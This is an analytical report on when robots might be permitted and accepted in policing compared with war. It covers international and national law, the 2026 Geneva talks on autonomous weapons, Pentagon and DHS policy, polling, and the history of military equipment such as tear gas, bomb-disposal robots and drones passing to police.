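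The main reply is that officers also misread people, and kill them out of fear. Reason (2020) gives the example of Philando Castile, whom a police officer shot in his car, and says that a robot wouldn't have fired unless someone had programmed it to. But Reason finds the argument unconvincing, because it assumes perfect programming and because hard ethical decisions take compassion and conscience as well as rules. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, describes a 2014 case that supports using robots. Police in Albuquerque used one to release chemical gas into a motel room where a man had barricaded himself with a gun, and he surrendered. The case is good evidence for sending a robot into a dangerous room, but it provides little evidence on whether to let one decide when to release the gas.

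Some lawyers reject a general ban. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, a chapter from a Leiden University thesis, accepts that machines may eventually meet the human-rights rules on force, but concludes that regular police use would still violate human dignity. For war, *Out of the loop* calls an outright ban "insupportable" and argues that only some autonomous weapons, or some uses of them, would be unlawful.

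Human Rights Watch thinks it implausible that machines could ever do what the right to life requires. Part of that technological forecast already looks weak. Human Rights Watch saw little prospect of a machine that could talk someone out of violence, but by 2025 people were holding long conversations with AI systems, although a hostage-taker may be less willing to talk to one. Heyns's point about the state's duty to its own people doesn't depend on what machines can do, so a police robot will still have to pass a harder legal test than a military one as the technology improves.

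The clearest existing rule comes from the Human Rights Committee, which stated in 2020 that police must never use fully autonomous weapons on an assembly if the weapons can apply lethal force without meaningful human intervention. This arguably doesn't cover a robot that fires only tear gas, or one that makes an arrest in an empty street. Amnesty International (2021) goes further, arguing that less-lethal robots without meaningful human control would also break human-rights law. The committee's interpretations carry weight, but governments often treat them as advice.

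### Where police have more freedom than soldiers

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids its members to use riot-control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare, but expressly allows them for law enforcement, including domestic riot control. A member state that uses a drone to drop tear gas into an enemy trench therefore breaks the treaty, while its police can lawfully use the same drone to drop tear gas on a riot if they meet the other rules. One reason for the ban in war is that soldiers who see gas coming can't tell whether it is lethal, and may respond with lethal gas.

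Similarly, an 1899 declaration bans the wartime use of bullets that expand in the body, but many police forces use them because they are less likely to pass through a suspect and hit someone behind him.

The law gives police more room than armies to disperse people with gas, so it isn't more permissive at war for all five policing tasks. Dispersing people with gas was also among the easier tasks to automate, if the aim is to drive everyone out of a square.

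### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members ended a review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. They gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

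Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Because the convention works by consensus, a single country can block a proposal. Russia's procedural objections also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

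Before the conference, the expert group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument without settling whether it would be binding. A United Nations transcript records that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the conference's outcome a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that the month before, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had supported negotiating an instrument.

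The talks are therefore unlikely to delay robot armies before 2028. Even if they led to a binding agreement, countries would still have to join it, and the three that opposed the idea in Geneva might stay out.

A strong agreement might not affect police robots, because a 2001 amendment to the convention extended it to civil wars but expressly excluded riots and other internal disturbances. Human Rights Watch (2025) complains that the talks have focused narrowly on the law of war, and prefers the General Assembly, where states could also consider human rights. It wants a treaty that covers policing in peacetime and bans autonomous weapons that target people. Heyns asked the UN in 2014 to deal with war and policing together, but twelve years later the main negotiations still cover only war.

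A treaty on war could still affect the police indirectly. If the large military powers gave up autonomous weapons that target people, companies would have less reason to develop them, and police forces would have fewer to buy. But companies left with such machines might look for customers the treaty didn't cover.

### American rules for soldiers' robots

The US Defense Department governs autonomous weapons through its own policy, Directive 3000.09. The current text, from January 2023, requires designs that allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must also pass realistic tests. Breaking Defense quotes a statement, made when the directive was released, that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

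American officials chose the word "judgment" because they found "control" misleading and too restrictive, as Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) explain in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*. A US delegation argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike controls the weapon but exercises little judgment. On this view, a commander could exercise judgment by deciding where and when to send a machine that then picks its own targets. Such delegation would be hard to reconcile with the police duty to judge each person.

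The Pentagon may soon loosen the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. The 90 days ran out on 3 September. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, with concerns about any revision that shortened testing or limited human judgment. In late July, when the update was still pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* noted that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. For those weapons, permission may be the last of the four dates, and the Pentagon could grant it by memo.

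The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write the requirement of "appropriate" human judgment into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon could then no longer drop the requirement by itself, but "appropriate" would be as vague in the law as it is in the Pentagon's directive.

### American rules at home

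The directive covers the Defense Department and doesn't govern police. The AI policy of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the border and immigration agencies, forbids agents to rely solely on an AI's output for an arrest, search or seizure. A September 2026 revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements, including its bans, as long as the exception complies with the law and government-wide policy. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the officer has to document the reasons for a waiver.

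The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 bars the US military from enforcing the law at home unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president send troops to put down a rebellion or enforce federal law when the ordinary authorities can't. An army robot with an army operator would presumably count as the military. But other laws let the Pentagon lend equipment to the police, so a military robot operated by the police might lawfully patrol a street where a soldier could not.

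American law on police force is also looser than the UN standards. Duck of Minerva, a politics blog, notes that US law allows officers "reasonable" force, which can be more than the minimum. According to FindLaw, the constitutional test treats force as reasonable if a suspect threatens serious physical harm to the officer or to others. FindLaw asks whether the same test applies when the suspect threatens a robot. Read literally, the test does not cover that threat, because the robot is property. If courts read it that way, a police robot could kill only to protect people, and would have less freedom to kill than a human officer has.

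No general federal rule stops police from killing by remote control. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, opposes armed police robots but accepts that remote lethal force can be constitutional. In 2016, Dallas police used a robot carrying a bomb to kill an active shooter. The Policing Project, a law-school centre, knows of no lethal use by US police since. According to the ACLU, police, industry and government broadly agree that drones inside the country should be unarmed. Such a consensus can last for years, but one shocking attack might end it.

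States have added firmer rules. California's AB 481, passed in 2021, requires police to have a city council or county board approve a written policy at a public meeting before they acquire or use military equipment. The law's definition of that equipment includes remotely piloted ground and air vehicles, even unarmed ones. A fully autonomous robot has no remote pilot, so lawyers may argue about whether the definition covers it. San Francisco's board was acting under this law when it first approved lethal police robots and then reversed its vote. North Dakota's 2015 law bans lethal weapons on police drones but not less-lethal ones.

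In the United States, permission for police robots will therefore come place by place. One county could approve a tear-gas drone ten years before its neighbour, while a single change in Washington would cover every army unit.

### Europe and China

The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that countries use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The act applies if the police borrow such a system, even briefly. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except in a few serious cases, such as searching for a kidnapped child or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. In those cases, police normally need advance approval from a judge or an independent authority. The act also lists high-risk police uses of AI that will need human oversight, including assessing evidence and predicting whether someone will offend.

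Firing tear gas isn't on the list. European AI law therefore regulates a police robot's camera more closely than its launcher, which stays under each country's ordinary rules for police weapons. The national security exclusion may be another gap, since a government facing large protests might claim that the exclusion covers its crowd-control system.

China's policing law gives coercive powers to officers, not equipment, The Next Web reports, and Hangzhou's traffic robots comply with it because they have no power to arrest anyone. Chinese cities can still greatly expand their use of robots to watch and direct people. For a robot to detain someone, the law would have to change, or an official would have to be willing to say that the robot is only the officer's tool, like handcuffs.

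National laws elsewhere vary widely. Heyns examined the laws of 146 states and found that many fell short of international standards, some glaringly, according to Unwanted Witness (2014). In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, he called in 2014 for a concerted effort to bring national laws into line with those standards. Where the law falls short, a robot could obey it and still break the UN standards.

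### When the supplier refuses

A company can also forbid uses that the law allows. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It did not object to military work in general. Forethought mentions reports that Claude was used in the US raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in choosing targets in the fighting with Iran.

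On 27 February, Hegseth directed that Anthropic be designated a "supply chain risk", a label that can shut a company out of defence work. The Pentagon swiftly signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI, which agreed to "any lawful use" of its products, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). Human Rights Watch adds that a January Pentagon memo on AI had apparently removed the requirement for appropriate human judgment.

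One of Anthropic's two conditions limited the use of robots in war, and the other limited surveillance at home. A contract for "any lawful use" leaves both to the law, and American law on autonomous weapons consists largely of a directive that the Pentagon writes for itself. The dispute may matter more for the attention it attracted. Forethought thinks it put both issues on the agenda in Congress, where the annual defence bill offers a regular chance to legislate.

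Anthropic's refusal probably delayed military robots only briefly, because the Pentagon had another supplier ready. A town's police might find a refusal harder to get around, because they buy less and a police chief can't threaten to exclude a company from the defence industry. If most makers of patrol robots refuse to arm them, as Knightscope does, their refusal could delay the police for longer than it would delay an army that can pay for its own design.

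### Ruling by decree

A ruler facing an uprising can't make the rules of war apply just by calling the protesters enemy fighters, because an armed conflict inside a country requires organised armed groups and sustained fighting. Even if those rules did apply, they wouldn't be entirely to his advantage, since he could no longer use tear gas against the fighters as a method of warfare.

A government could also declare an emergency. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the treaty behind most of these rules, lets governments suspend some rights, including the right to peaceful assembly, when an emergency threatens the life of the nation, but never the right to life. The Basic Principles also rule out political instability as an excuse for departing from them. A government could therefore lawfully ban a demonstration for a time, but it could not let robots shoot the people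 who came anyway.

In practice, the strength of a rule depends on who can change it and whether anyone would punish a violation.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Who could loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | US military | The Pentagon or the president |
| Homeland Security's AI policy | Agents of that department | Its chief AI officer, by waiver |
| California's AB 481 | Police in California | The state legislature; local boards can approve particular machines |
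| EU AI Act | Police in the EU, but not armies | The European Parliament and member governments together |
| China's policing law | Chinese police | The national legislature, which the Communist Party controls |
| Right to life under the Covenant | Every state that has joined, at war and at home | No government acting alone |

The last rule is the hardest to change, but a government can break it, as Haiti's appears to have done with its drone strikes. A government willing to do this can grant permission in an afternoon.

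Peacetime law can still slow such a government down, because it can lift a ban by decree but then has to acquire the robots. Suppose a country has banned armed police robots for ten years and a president lifts the ban overnight. The police would have no armed robots, trained operators or spare parts. Even with factories that can supply robots quickly, buying a fleet could take most of a year. The delay would be much shorter if the army already had suitable robots and its commanders agreed to lend them.

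Fear of a later trial also deters people from carrying out unlawful orders. South Korea's police chief got 12 years for carrying out such orders during the martial-law attempt of 2024, which will probably make the next chief more wary of following them. The threat of trial can't deter a robot, only the people who send it, and Human Rights Watch points out that prosecutors may struggle to convict an operator for something a machine did unpredictably. If a president needs only a few loyal operators, far fewer people have to be willing to risk prosecution.

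Forethought suggests building limits into the machines themselves. These would cap the autonomous force that one person can command, require several people to authorise its use, and stop weapons from working in particular areas, which is called geofencing. An army robot geofenced out of its own country couldn't be used against a crowd in the capital until someone changed its software. How long that took would depend on who controlled the software, and a president who planned ahead would give that control to an ally.

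## Would the public accept robot police sooner than robot soldiers?

Public opinion can stop the use of a robot even when the robot works, factories can supply it and no law forbids it. It can affect two of the four dates, because voters can press lawmakers to withhold permission and an angry public can persuade a police chief to send a machine back.

No pollster appears to have asked the same people about both robot police and robot soldiers, so surveys can't yet show which the public would accept first. Separate polls suggest that acceptance depends on the task. For example, most British people want their police to use AI, but many people in every country dislike the idea of a machine that decides by itself to kill.

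### Opinion on robots in war

The widest poll on autonomous weapons covered 18,795 people in 26 countries in 2018 (date from Human Rights Watch, 2019). The question described weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, unlike drones whose targets people select. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that 22 per cent supported using them in war. Indians were the most favourable, with 50 per cent for and 37 per cent against.

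Pollsters have since asked Americans other questions. For *Morality* (2022), YouGov asked 2,000 US citizens whether military robots that decide on their own whether to kill are morally acceptable. Gallup asked about developing weapons that use AI, in a poll reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

| Question put to Americans | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Using weapons in war that select and attack targets alone (Ipsos, 2018) | 24% | 52% |
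| Military robots deciding alone whether to kill (YouGov, 2022) | 21% | 58% |
| Developing AI-enabled weapons for military conflicts (Gallup, 2025) | 39% | 48% |

An AI-enabled weapon may still leave the decision to a person, so these figures don't show that Americans are becoming more willing to accept weapons that kill without a human decision. Gallup also found that opinions changed when people were told to suppose that another country was building AI-enabled weapons. Police robots have no close equivalent to this competition, since a city doesn't fall behind if a neighbouring city's police buy robots first.

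Respondents in the largest recent study seem more favourable to military robots. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026, asking them to rate six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The most extreme use, a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention, got the lowest rating in every country. But its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

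The war in Ukraine may have changed minds since 2018, but the wording probably helped too. A system that defends against "enemy units" sounds better than one that picks its own targets, and Jungherr and colleagues expect an attacking weapon would meet stronger moral objections. They also found that people who think AI benefits society rate military AI more highly. Even for the fully autonomous system, this belief predicted ratings about four times as strongly as moral opposition to machines that kill.

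Support for autonomous weapons also depends on whether people believe these weapons make more errors than those with human operators, according to *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment with American participants. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested how people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China reacted to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Reactions were similar in all four countries, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

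If public support depends on how accurately robots identify targets, people should accept robot soldiers before robot police. A drone can identify targets more easily over an open front line than it can find fifty violent people in a crowd of 10,000.

### Opinion on police machines

The best figures on policing come from a British study of 10,114 people, *Citizen Consultation on the Police Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by CENTRIC, a research centre that works with police. The study found that 61.3 per cent supported police use of AI and 19.1 per cent opposed it. But only 36.0 per cent trusted AI to make policing decisions by itself, while 54.9 per cent trusted the police to use it as an aid.

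People were most willing to let the police use AI to identify terrorists and those who sexually exploit children. They were least willing to let it answer emergency calls, although that requires no force. Their greatest worry was that police would blame the AI when something went wrong. These answers concern AI in general, and people who accept software that searches a suspect's hard drive may still object to a robot outside the local school.

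British polling also shows why separate polls are hard to compare. The 36.0 per cent is the share of people who trust police AI to decide alone, while the 3.89 for the autonomous weapon is an average rating of how appropriate people consider it. The polls also cover different kinds of decision, since a policing decision might be which burglary to investigate first, while the military system destroys whatever it finds.

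An American poll came closer by asking the same voters about war and about surveillance at home. Rocco, in *New Poll*, reports that 75 per cent wanted meaningful human judgment in decisions to use lethal force in war, and 76 per cent were concerned that AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance of Americans. The poll was conducted for an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, and didn't ask about police robots. A memo from the think tank ITIF (2026) reports that 79 per cent of Americans want a human to make the final decision before "any use of lethal force". Taken literally, that phrase includes force used by police, but other questions in the poll were about the military, so respondents may have been thinking only of war.

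A proper test would describe the same machine, with the same weapon and error rate, and change only whether it faces an enemy soldier or a fellow citizen. It would also need an unarmed version, because people's objections to a wheeled robot that only carries a camera may have little to do with killing.

### Robots that American cities rejected

New York's police leased an unarmed Boston Dynamics robot dog with cameras, lights and a two-way radio. They ended the lease in 2021 after a public outcry, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had complained that the police were testing "surveillance ground drones" on poor communities of colour.

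In April 2023 the New York police announced that they were bringing back the robot dog, which the outcry of 2021 had kept away for about two years. The Legal Aid Society, which represents poor New Yorkers, objected that the public hadn't had the required 45 days to comment. The police kept the dog, and their policy on such machines, *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), still lists it.

The city's subway robot, a Knightscope K5, did worse. It worked nights at Times Square station for two months before Mayor Eric Adams retired it in February 2024. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes Toward AI-powered Robots in Policing*, blame its retirement on repeated vandalism, privacy worries and passengers hardly using its emergency button. City leaders didn't explain the decision when the news outlet Proof News asked, so it is unclear how much public dislike mattered.

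San Francisco is a clearer case of public pressure. On 29 November 2022, its Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use potentially lethal robots in emergencies (Fortune, 2022). A week later, in a second vote that is normally a formality, the board banned such use "for now" and sent the question back to a committee. Fortune reports that the second vote was unanimous, but the San Francisco Chronicle, quoted in Slashdot's *San Francisco Halts 'Killer Robots' Police Policy Following Backlash*, reports that it was 8–3.

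According to the ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate*, many San Francisco supervisors heard from residents between the two votes, and those already leaning towards a ban got the public support they needed to change sides. The ACLU campaigned against the robots, so it has a reason to credit the public, but a reversal within a week is hard to explain without public pressure.

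The San Francisco robots would have been under remote control, with a police officer deciding whether to kill. US forces have killed people abroad in a similar way, with remotely piloted drones, for more than twenty years. The city therefore rejected a much milder step than using the autonomous weapons in the polls.

After public opposition, Oakland's police dropped a plan to put shotguns on robots and decided to equip them with pepper spray instead, according to Fortune. More than 500 Californian police and sheriff's departments were seeking approval for their military-grade equipment at the time, but only San Francisco and Oakland had discussed lethal robots. Many of the policies already approved were vague about armed robots. Some departments may have assumed they had permission, and the public may not have known there was anything to object to.

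In June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, the stun gun maker Axon announced plans for a remote-controlled drone with a Taser to stop school shootings. Most of its AI ethics board had already advised against even a limited trial, and nine of the twelve members then resigned. Axon paused the project within days. It has since expanded its business in unarmed drones, selling camera drones to police with the manufacturer Skydio, and in 2024 it bought Dedrone, which makes drone-detection systems.

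However, public outrage is rarely the reason a security robot is withdrawn. By August 2026 Proof News had found at least 21 deployments of security robots in the United States since 2015, including some at private sites such as shopping centres, and at least 13 had ended. Most of the owners who gave a reason said the robot worked badly or there was no money for it.

Dublin, Ohio, planned to keep a Knightscope robot in a park for two years but removed it after less than ten months, during which it identified no crimes. San Antonio's airport tried one for a month and found that it struggled to scan badges and find its way around. In Salem, Oregon, three robots from another company, Daxbot, patrolled a car park for three months until the funding ended. These places might well have kept a robot that did the job, so it would be wrong to count all thirteen cases as public rejections.

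### Is a distant war easier to accept?

The San Francisco case fits the idea that people resist police robots because they expect to encounter them, while war happens somewhere else. Residents can speak at a board meeting to the supervisors who will vote, but opponents of a new military drone have no such meeting to attend and may not hear about the drone until soldiers have used it.

But people who have reason to fear a war nearby don't seem to be put off by military robots. Taiwan faces a direct threat from China, and support for military AI is higher there than in most of the other countries that Jungherr and colleagues surveyed. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrust Russia more are slightly more supportive. If distance made military robots acceptable, a nearby threat should reduce support.

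Whom people imagine as the target may matter more. A Finn can picture a military robot facing a Russian soldier, while a San Franciscan can picture a police robot facing himself. Ocasio-Cortez's complaint fits this explanation, because she objected to which communities the police were using the dog in. If the explanation is right, support for police robots should be lowest among people who expect the police to stop them, which a survey could easily check.

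Police robots are more acceptable for some crimes, such as terrorism, because few people expect to be mistaken for a terrorist. San Francisco's police defended lethal robots by citing the mass shooting in Las Vegas, and Axon announced its Taser drone after the school shooting in Uvalde. Good Authority describes split reactions when Dallas police used a robot in 2016 to kill a gunman who had murdered five officers. One terrible attack might therefore win permission for police robots even where years of lobbying had failed. No survey appears to have tested whether support is also higher in places where ordinary crime is common.

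Staff shortages are another argument for police robots. In WORLD's *Policing robots make the rounds*, Knightscope's chief executive, William Santana Li, says there are too few officers to monitor the United States. But a city short of police can also hire private guards, who earn about half as much as officers. Knightscope bought a guard company in 2026 and now plans to combine robots with people.

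People may also get used to robots through harmless patrols. In a March 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 47 per cent of Americans expected AI to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society. Among people who had seen others use AI but never used it themselves, the figure was 62 per cent. The difference may arise because using AI reduces fear of it, or because people who fear AI avoid using it. General views of AI strongly predict support for military AI, so good experiences with chatbots could make robot soldiers more acceptable as well as robot police.

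People who are familiar with a robot don't necessarily respect it. In Tempe, Arizona, Adam Pioth often visited a Daxbot that ordered him to leave the premises, and his video of someone outwitting it became popular. When the robots disappeared, he posted a fond farewell. That kind of affection wouldn't be enough for a police force that wants people to obey its robots.

### What do Chinese people think?

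Chinese people seem more favourable to military robots than people in most other countries, but the evidence is mixed. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, 32 per cent of Chinese participants supported autonomous weapons, more than in most countries, but 60 per cent opposed them. Rosendorf and colleagues found higher support in China than in the United States, Brazil or Germany, and Jungherr and colleagues also found comparatively high support in China.

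None of these surveys asked about police robots. Chen and colleagues asked about them in May 2025, but surveyed police officers rather than the public. Ivan Sun, the criminologist who expects robots that can make arrests by 2031, co-wrote the paper. The researchers showed 1,194 officers in a northern Chinese city two short simulated videos. In one, a friendly humanoid comforts a lost girl. In the other, a humanoid meets a suspicious person in a dark alley, recognises his face and gathers information.

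On a scale from 1 to 6, officers' average support was about 4.5 for the friendly robot and 4.6 for the crime-fighting one. More stressed officers were slightly more supportive after adjusting for other differences, which fits the idea that overworked police want help. But the researchers recruited through internal police chat groups and couldn't check whether the participants were typical of the city's force. They also left out 1,349 auxiliary officers, who work on contract and may have more reason to fear that a robot will take their jobs.

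The paper describes the Chinese public as generally receptive to automated authority, and cites an Ipsos survey in which 80 per cent of people in China supported AI, compared with 39 per cent in Australia. Support for AI is weak evidence of support for police robots. Far fewer British people trusted police AI to decide alone than supported its use in general, and the same could be true in China.

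Chinese participants may also avoid criticising the government, even in an anonymous survey. Although 60 per cent opposed autonomous weapons in 2018, that was a safe answer because China's government had itself called for a ban on their use earlier that year. It would be harder to answer honestly about robots that the local police had just put on the street. If a poll ever finds high Chinese support for police robots, it should therefore be treated as weaker evidence of public acceptance than the same figure from Finland.

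### Consent and submission

A city council that wants police robots needs enough public consent to survive the next vote, while an authoritarian government only needs people not to resist, and people may put up with a robot they hate. Tourists crowded around Hangzhou's traffic robots out of curiosity, but the police could have kept the robots there even if everyone had walked past in disgust.

The difference is one of degree. New York's police brought back their robot dog without winning over its critics, and most New Yorkers presumably put up with it. Authoritarian governments have reasons to avoid annoying people needlessly. The South China Morning Post reports a warning that poor regulation of police robots, and too much faith in technology over human policing, could alienate the Chinese public from the police.

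Submission also depends on what the robot does. A cyclist loses nothing by letting a robot remind him to wear a helmet, so his patience is poor evidence of how he would react to a robot that fired tear gas at him. A government that relies on submission and forbids open criticism may not learn how people feel about riot robots until it has deployed them against a crowd.

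## How do military machines come to be used at home, and how fast?

A government can put robots on its streets without designing any for the police, either by giving the police equipment the army has already used or by sending in the army with its own machines. Passing on equipment has usually taken years, while an order to the army can take effect the same night. The American roboticists Arkin and Sukhatme (2015) asked in *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* whether autonomous military technology might end up in "policing operations against domestic groups". Older technology gives some idea of how that happens.

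### Tear gas after the First World War

The British, French and Germans began using poison gas in 1915, according to History News Network. *Tear Gas* (Feigenbaum, 2017) describes a demonstration held six years later, in July 1921, in which 200 American policemen agreed to be gassed in a field. A colleague of General Amos Fries, who ran the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, staged it for the Philadelphia police and the press. The police superintendent picked his strongest men and told them to capture six men armed with 150 tear-gas bombs. They charged three times and retreated weeping each time.

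Within a few months, the city council voted $2,500 to equip a fifty-man police "gas battalion", and Fries supplied chemicals and equipment free, according to PhillyHistory's *Philadelphia and the American Infatuation with Tear Gas* (2016).

Fries had a reason to hurry, because police work gave the Chemical Warfare Service a purpose in peacetime. In 1919 he had written to a friend that the army's chief of staff was trying to abolish the service. Army leaders feared that using chemical weapons on civilians could be dangerous, but they issued guidelines for it in 1921.

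By 1927 private companies were designing gas weapons for the police, and the army was testing them. One shell would have been little help to a soldier. It proved useless outdoors, and although it could seriously injure someone less than 20 feet away, it would stop a determined armed man only at point-blank range.

### Robots and drones

The bomb-disposal robot took longer to reach the police. British bomb-disposal soldiers in Northern Ireland asked for a remote-controlled machine, and in 1972 they got one based on a powered garden wheelbarrow, according to the RAF Museum's *Remotec Wheelbarrow, Mk.7*. Toronto police had a robot by 1984, when Brazao (1984), in *Robot goes into action in briefcase bomb scare*, photographed officers preparing it to enter a bank. Police may have used such robots earlier, since Mahler (1982), in *Approach by remote control*, photographed a similar machine for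 the same newspaper, though the caption doesn't name its owner.

Most police forces waited much longer than Toronto's. The bomb squad in Ventura County, California, got its first robot in 1993, five years after asking for one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deputies Will Soon Send a Robot Into Harm's Way* (1993). It cost $120,000. In 2004 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, hoped a cheaper model would let more of the country's roughly 550 bomb squads own one. By 2015 more than 90 per cent of American police bomb squads used robots from a single maker, Remotec, according to NPR (2016). The idea of using robots for bomb disposal therefore took at most 12 years to pass from an army to a police force, and about 43 years to reach nearly every American bomb squad.

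The lag between military and domestic use of surveillance drones depends heavily on which starting date is used. The US military flew Predator drones over Bosnia in 1995. The US border agency began flying them in 2005, ten years later, and in 2011, sixteen years after Bosnia, a North Dakota sheriff borrowed one from the agency during a standoff with an armed family. But American forces had already flown unmanned reconnaissance aircraft in the 1960s, about forty years before the border agency flew Predators. Many police drones today are ordinary commercial quadcopters that never belonged to a military.

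The lag for armed drones also depends on the starting point. A Predator fired missiles in Afghanistan in 2001, 24 years before Haiti's task force began its attacks. But Haiti's explosive quadcopters are much more like the cheap drones that spread through the war in Ukraine from 2022, and counting from then gives a lag of three years.

| Equipment | Use in war or by an army | Use in keeping order | Lag |
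|---|---|---|---|
| Tear gas | 1915, Western Front | 1921, Philadelphia | 6 years |
| Bomb-disposal robot | 1972, Northern Ireland | 1984, Toronto | At most 12 years |
| Surveillance drone | 1995, Bosnia | 2005, US border | 10 years |
| Armed drone, then tear-gas drone | 2001, Afghanistan | 2018, Gaza fence | 17 years |
| Cheap explosive drone | 2022, Ukraine | 2025, Haiti | 3 years |

### Giving surplus equipment away

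The United States routinely gives surplus military equipment to police and other civil agencies through the Defense Logistics Agency's 1033 program. In *Law Enforcement Robots Datasheet*, Gettinger and Holland Michel (2016) found 987 robots in the program's records, 597 of which had gone to local agencies. The police did not pay for the robots. The most common was the MARCbot, a small remote-controlled machine developed in the early 2000s to deal with roadside bombs in Iraq.

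The records list 3 robot transfers in 2003, 43 in 2011, 143 in 2014 and 201 in the first months of 2016. The actual rise may have been smaller, because the list includes only robots still in use in July 2016, and the police had probably scrapped many of the older ones. But the timing fits the American withdrawal from Iraq at the end of 2011. As with tear gas, the police got the equipment in large quantities once the army needed it less.

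If that pattern holds, a ceasefire in Ukraine could increase police use of robots more than a new design would. It could leave depots full of drones and ground robots, and manufacturers looking for new customers.

It is unclear what the police have gained from the program. After the Ferguson protests of 2014, President Obama barred the program from giving local police some of its most military equipment, such as grenade launchers and tracked armoured vehicles. President Trump reversed this in 2017, citing research that claimed police militarisation reduces crime, according to LSU's *New Study Findings* (2020). Two economics papers had reached that conclusion using data from a 2014 freedom-of-information request.

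Anna Gunderson and colleagues then compared those data with more detailed audit records. In *Counterevidence of crime reduction effects from federal grants* (2020), they report that the 2014 data were flawed and that the better data give no evidence that crime fell. According to the University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* (2020), another political scientist, Kenneth Lowande, found little sign that taking equipment away affects violent crime or officers' safety. He also found that the data problems undermine studies claiming that military equipment makes police more violent.

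These studies cover military equipment in general, so they don't show whether robots help. Police might still accept free robots without proof that they help, because hundreds of agencies accepted free equipment that had no well-established effect on crime.

### Dallas, 7 July 2016

Police who already own a robot can find a new use for it within hours. On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson opened fire on officers at a protest in Dallas, Texas, killing five and wounding seven. Police cornered him in a building, where they traded gunfire and negotiated with him for hours. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, the police chief told his tactical team to devise a plan that wouldn't endanger more officers. The team used a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot to place a pound of explosive behind a wall next to Johnson,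 and the blast killed him.

It was apparently the first time American police had deliberately killed someone with a robot. Holland Michel told Fortune (2016) that he had seen nothing to suggest police departments were planning to do this. But the head of the largest police union told NPR that tactical teams had been training for that kind of scenario, so the idea may have been less surprising to police. US troops in Iraq had already taped explosives to similar machines, according to Peter Singer, who studies military robots.

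The robot was an Andros, from the same line as the one Ventura County bought in 1993. In 2015, police in San Jose, California, used an Andros to bring a phone and a pizza to an armed man on a motorway bridge, and eventually talked him out of suicide. The capability and stock dates for carrying a bomb to a suspect had therefore passed years before the Dallas shooting. No general federal rule prohibited this use, so permission was largely in place too, and the only remaining step, adoption, took a few hours.

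Some police officials feared that other departments would copy Dallas. Other experts thought the circumstances were unusual and that police would rarely need the tactic. Those experts seem to have been right so far, although American police have had the robots to repeat it for ten years. Counting police robots in June 2016 would not have helped anyone predict the first killing, and doing so in August would have been a poor way to predict how many would follow.

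Police departments also had few rules in place. A retired sheriff told The Texas Tribune (2016) that the killing was reasonable given the danger to officers, but that departments needed new guidelines for such uses.

### When the police had it first

Equipment also moves from police to the military. The Taser began as a civilian invention in the early 1970s. Los Angeles police were using it by 1991, when an officer shocked Rodney King with one while police were beating him, but the US military did not buy Tasers in quantity until the 2000s.

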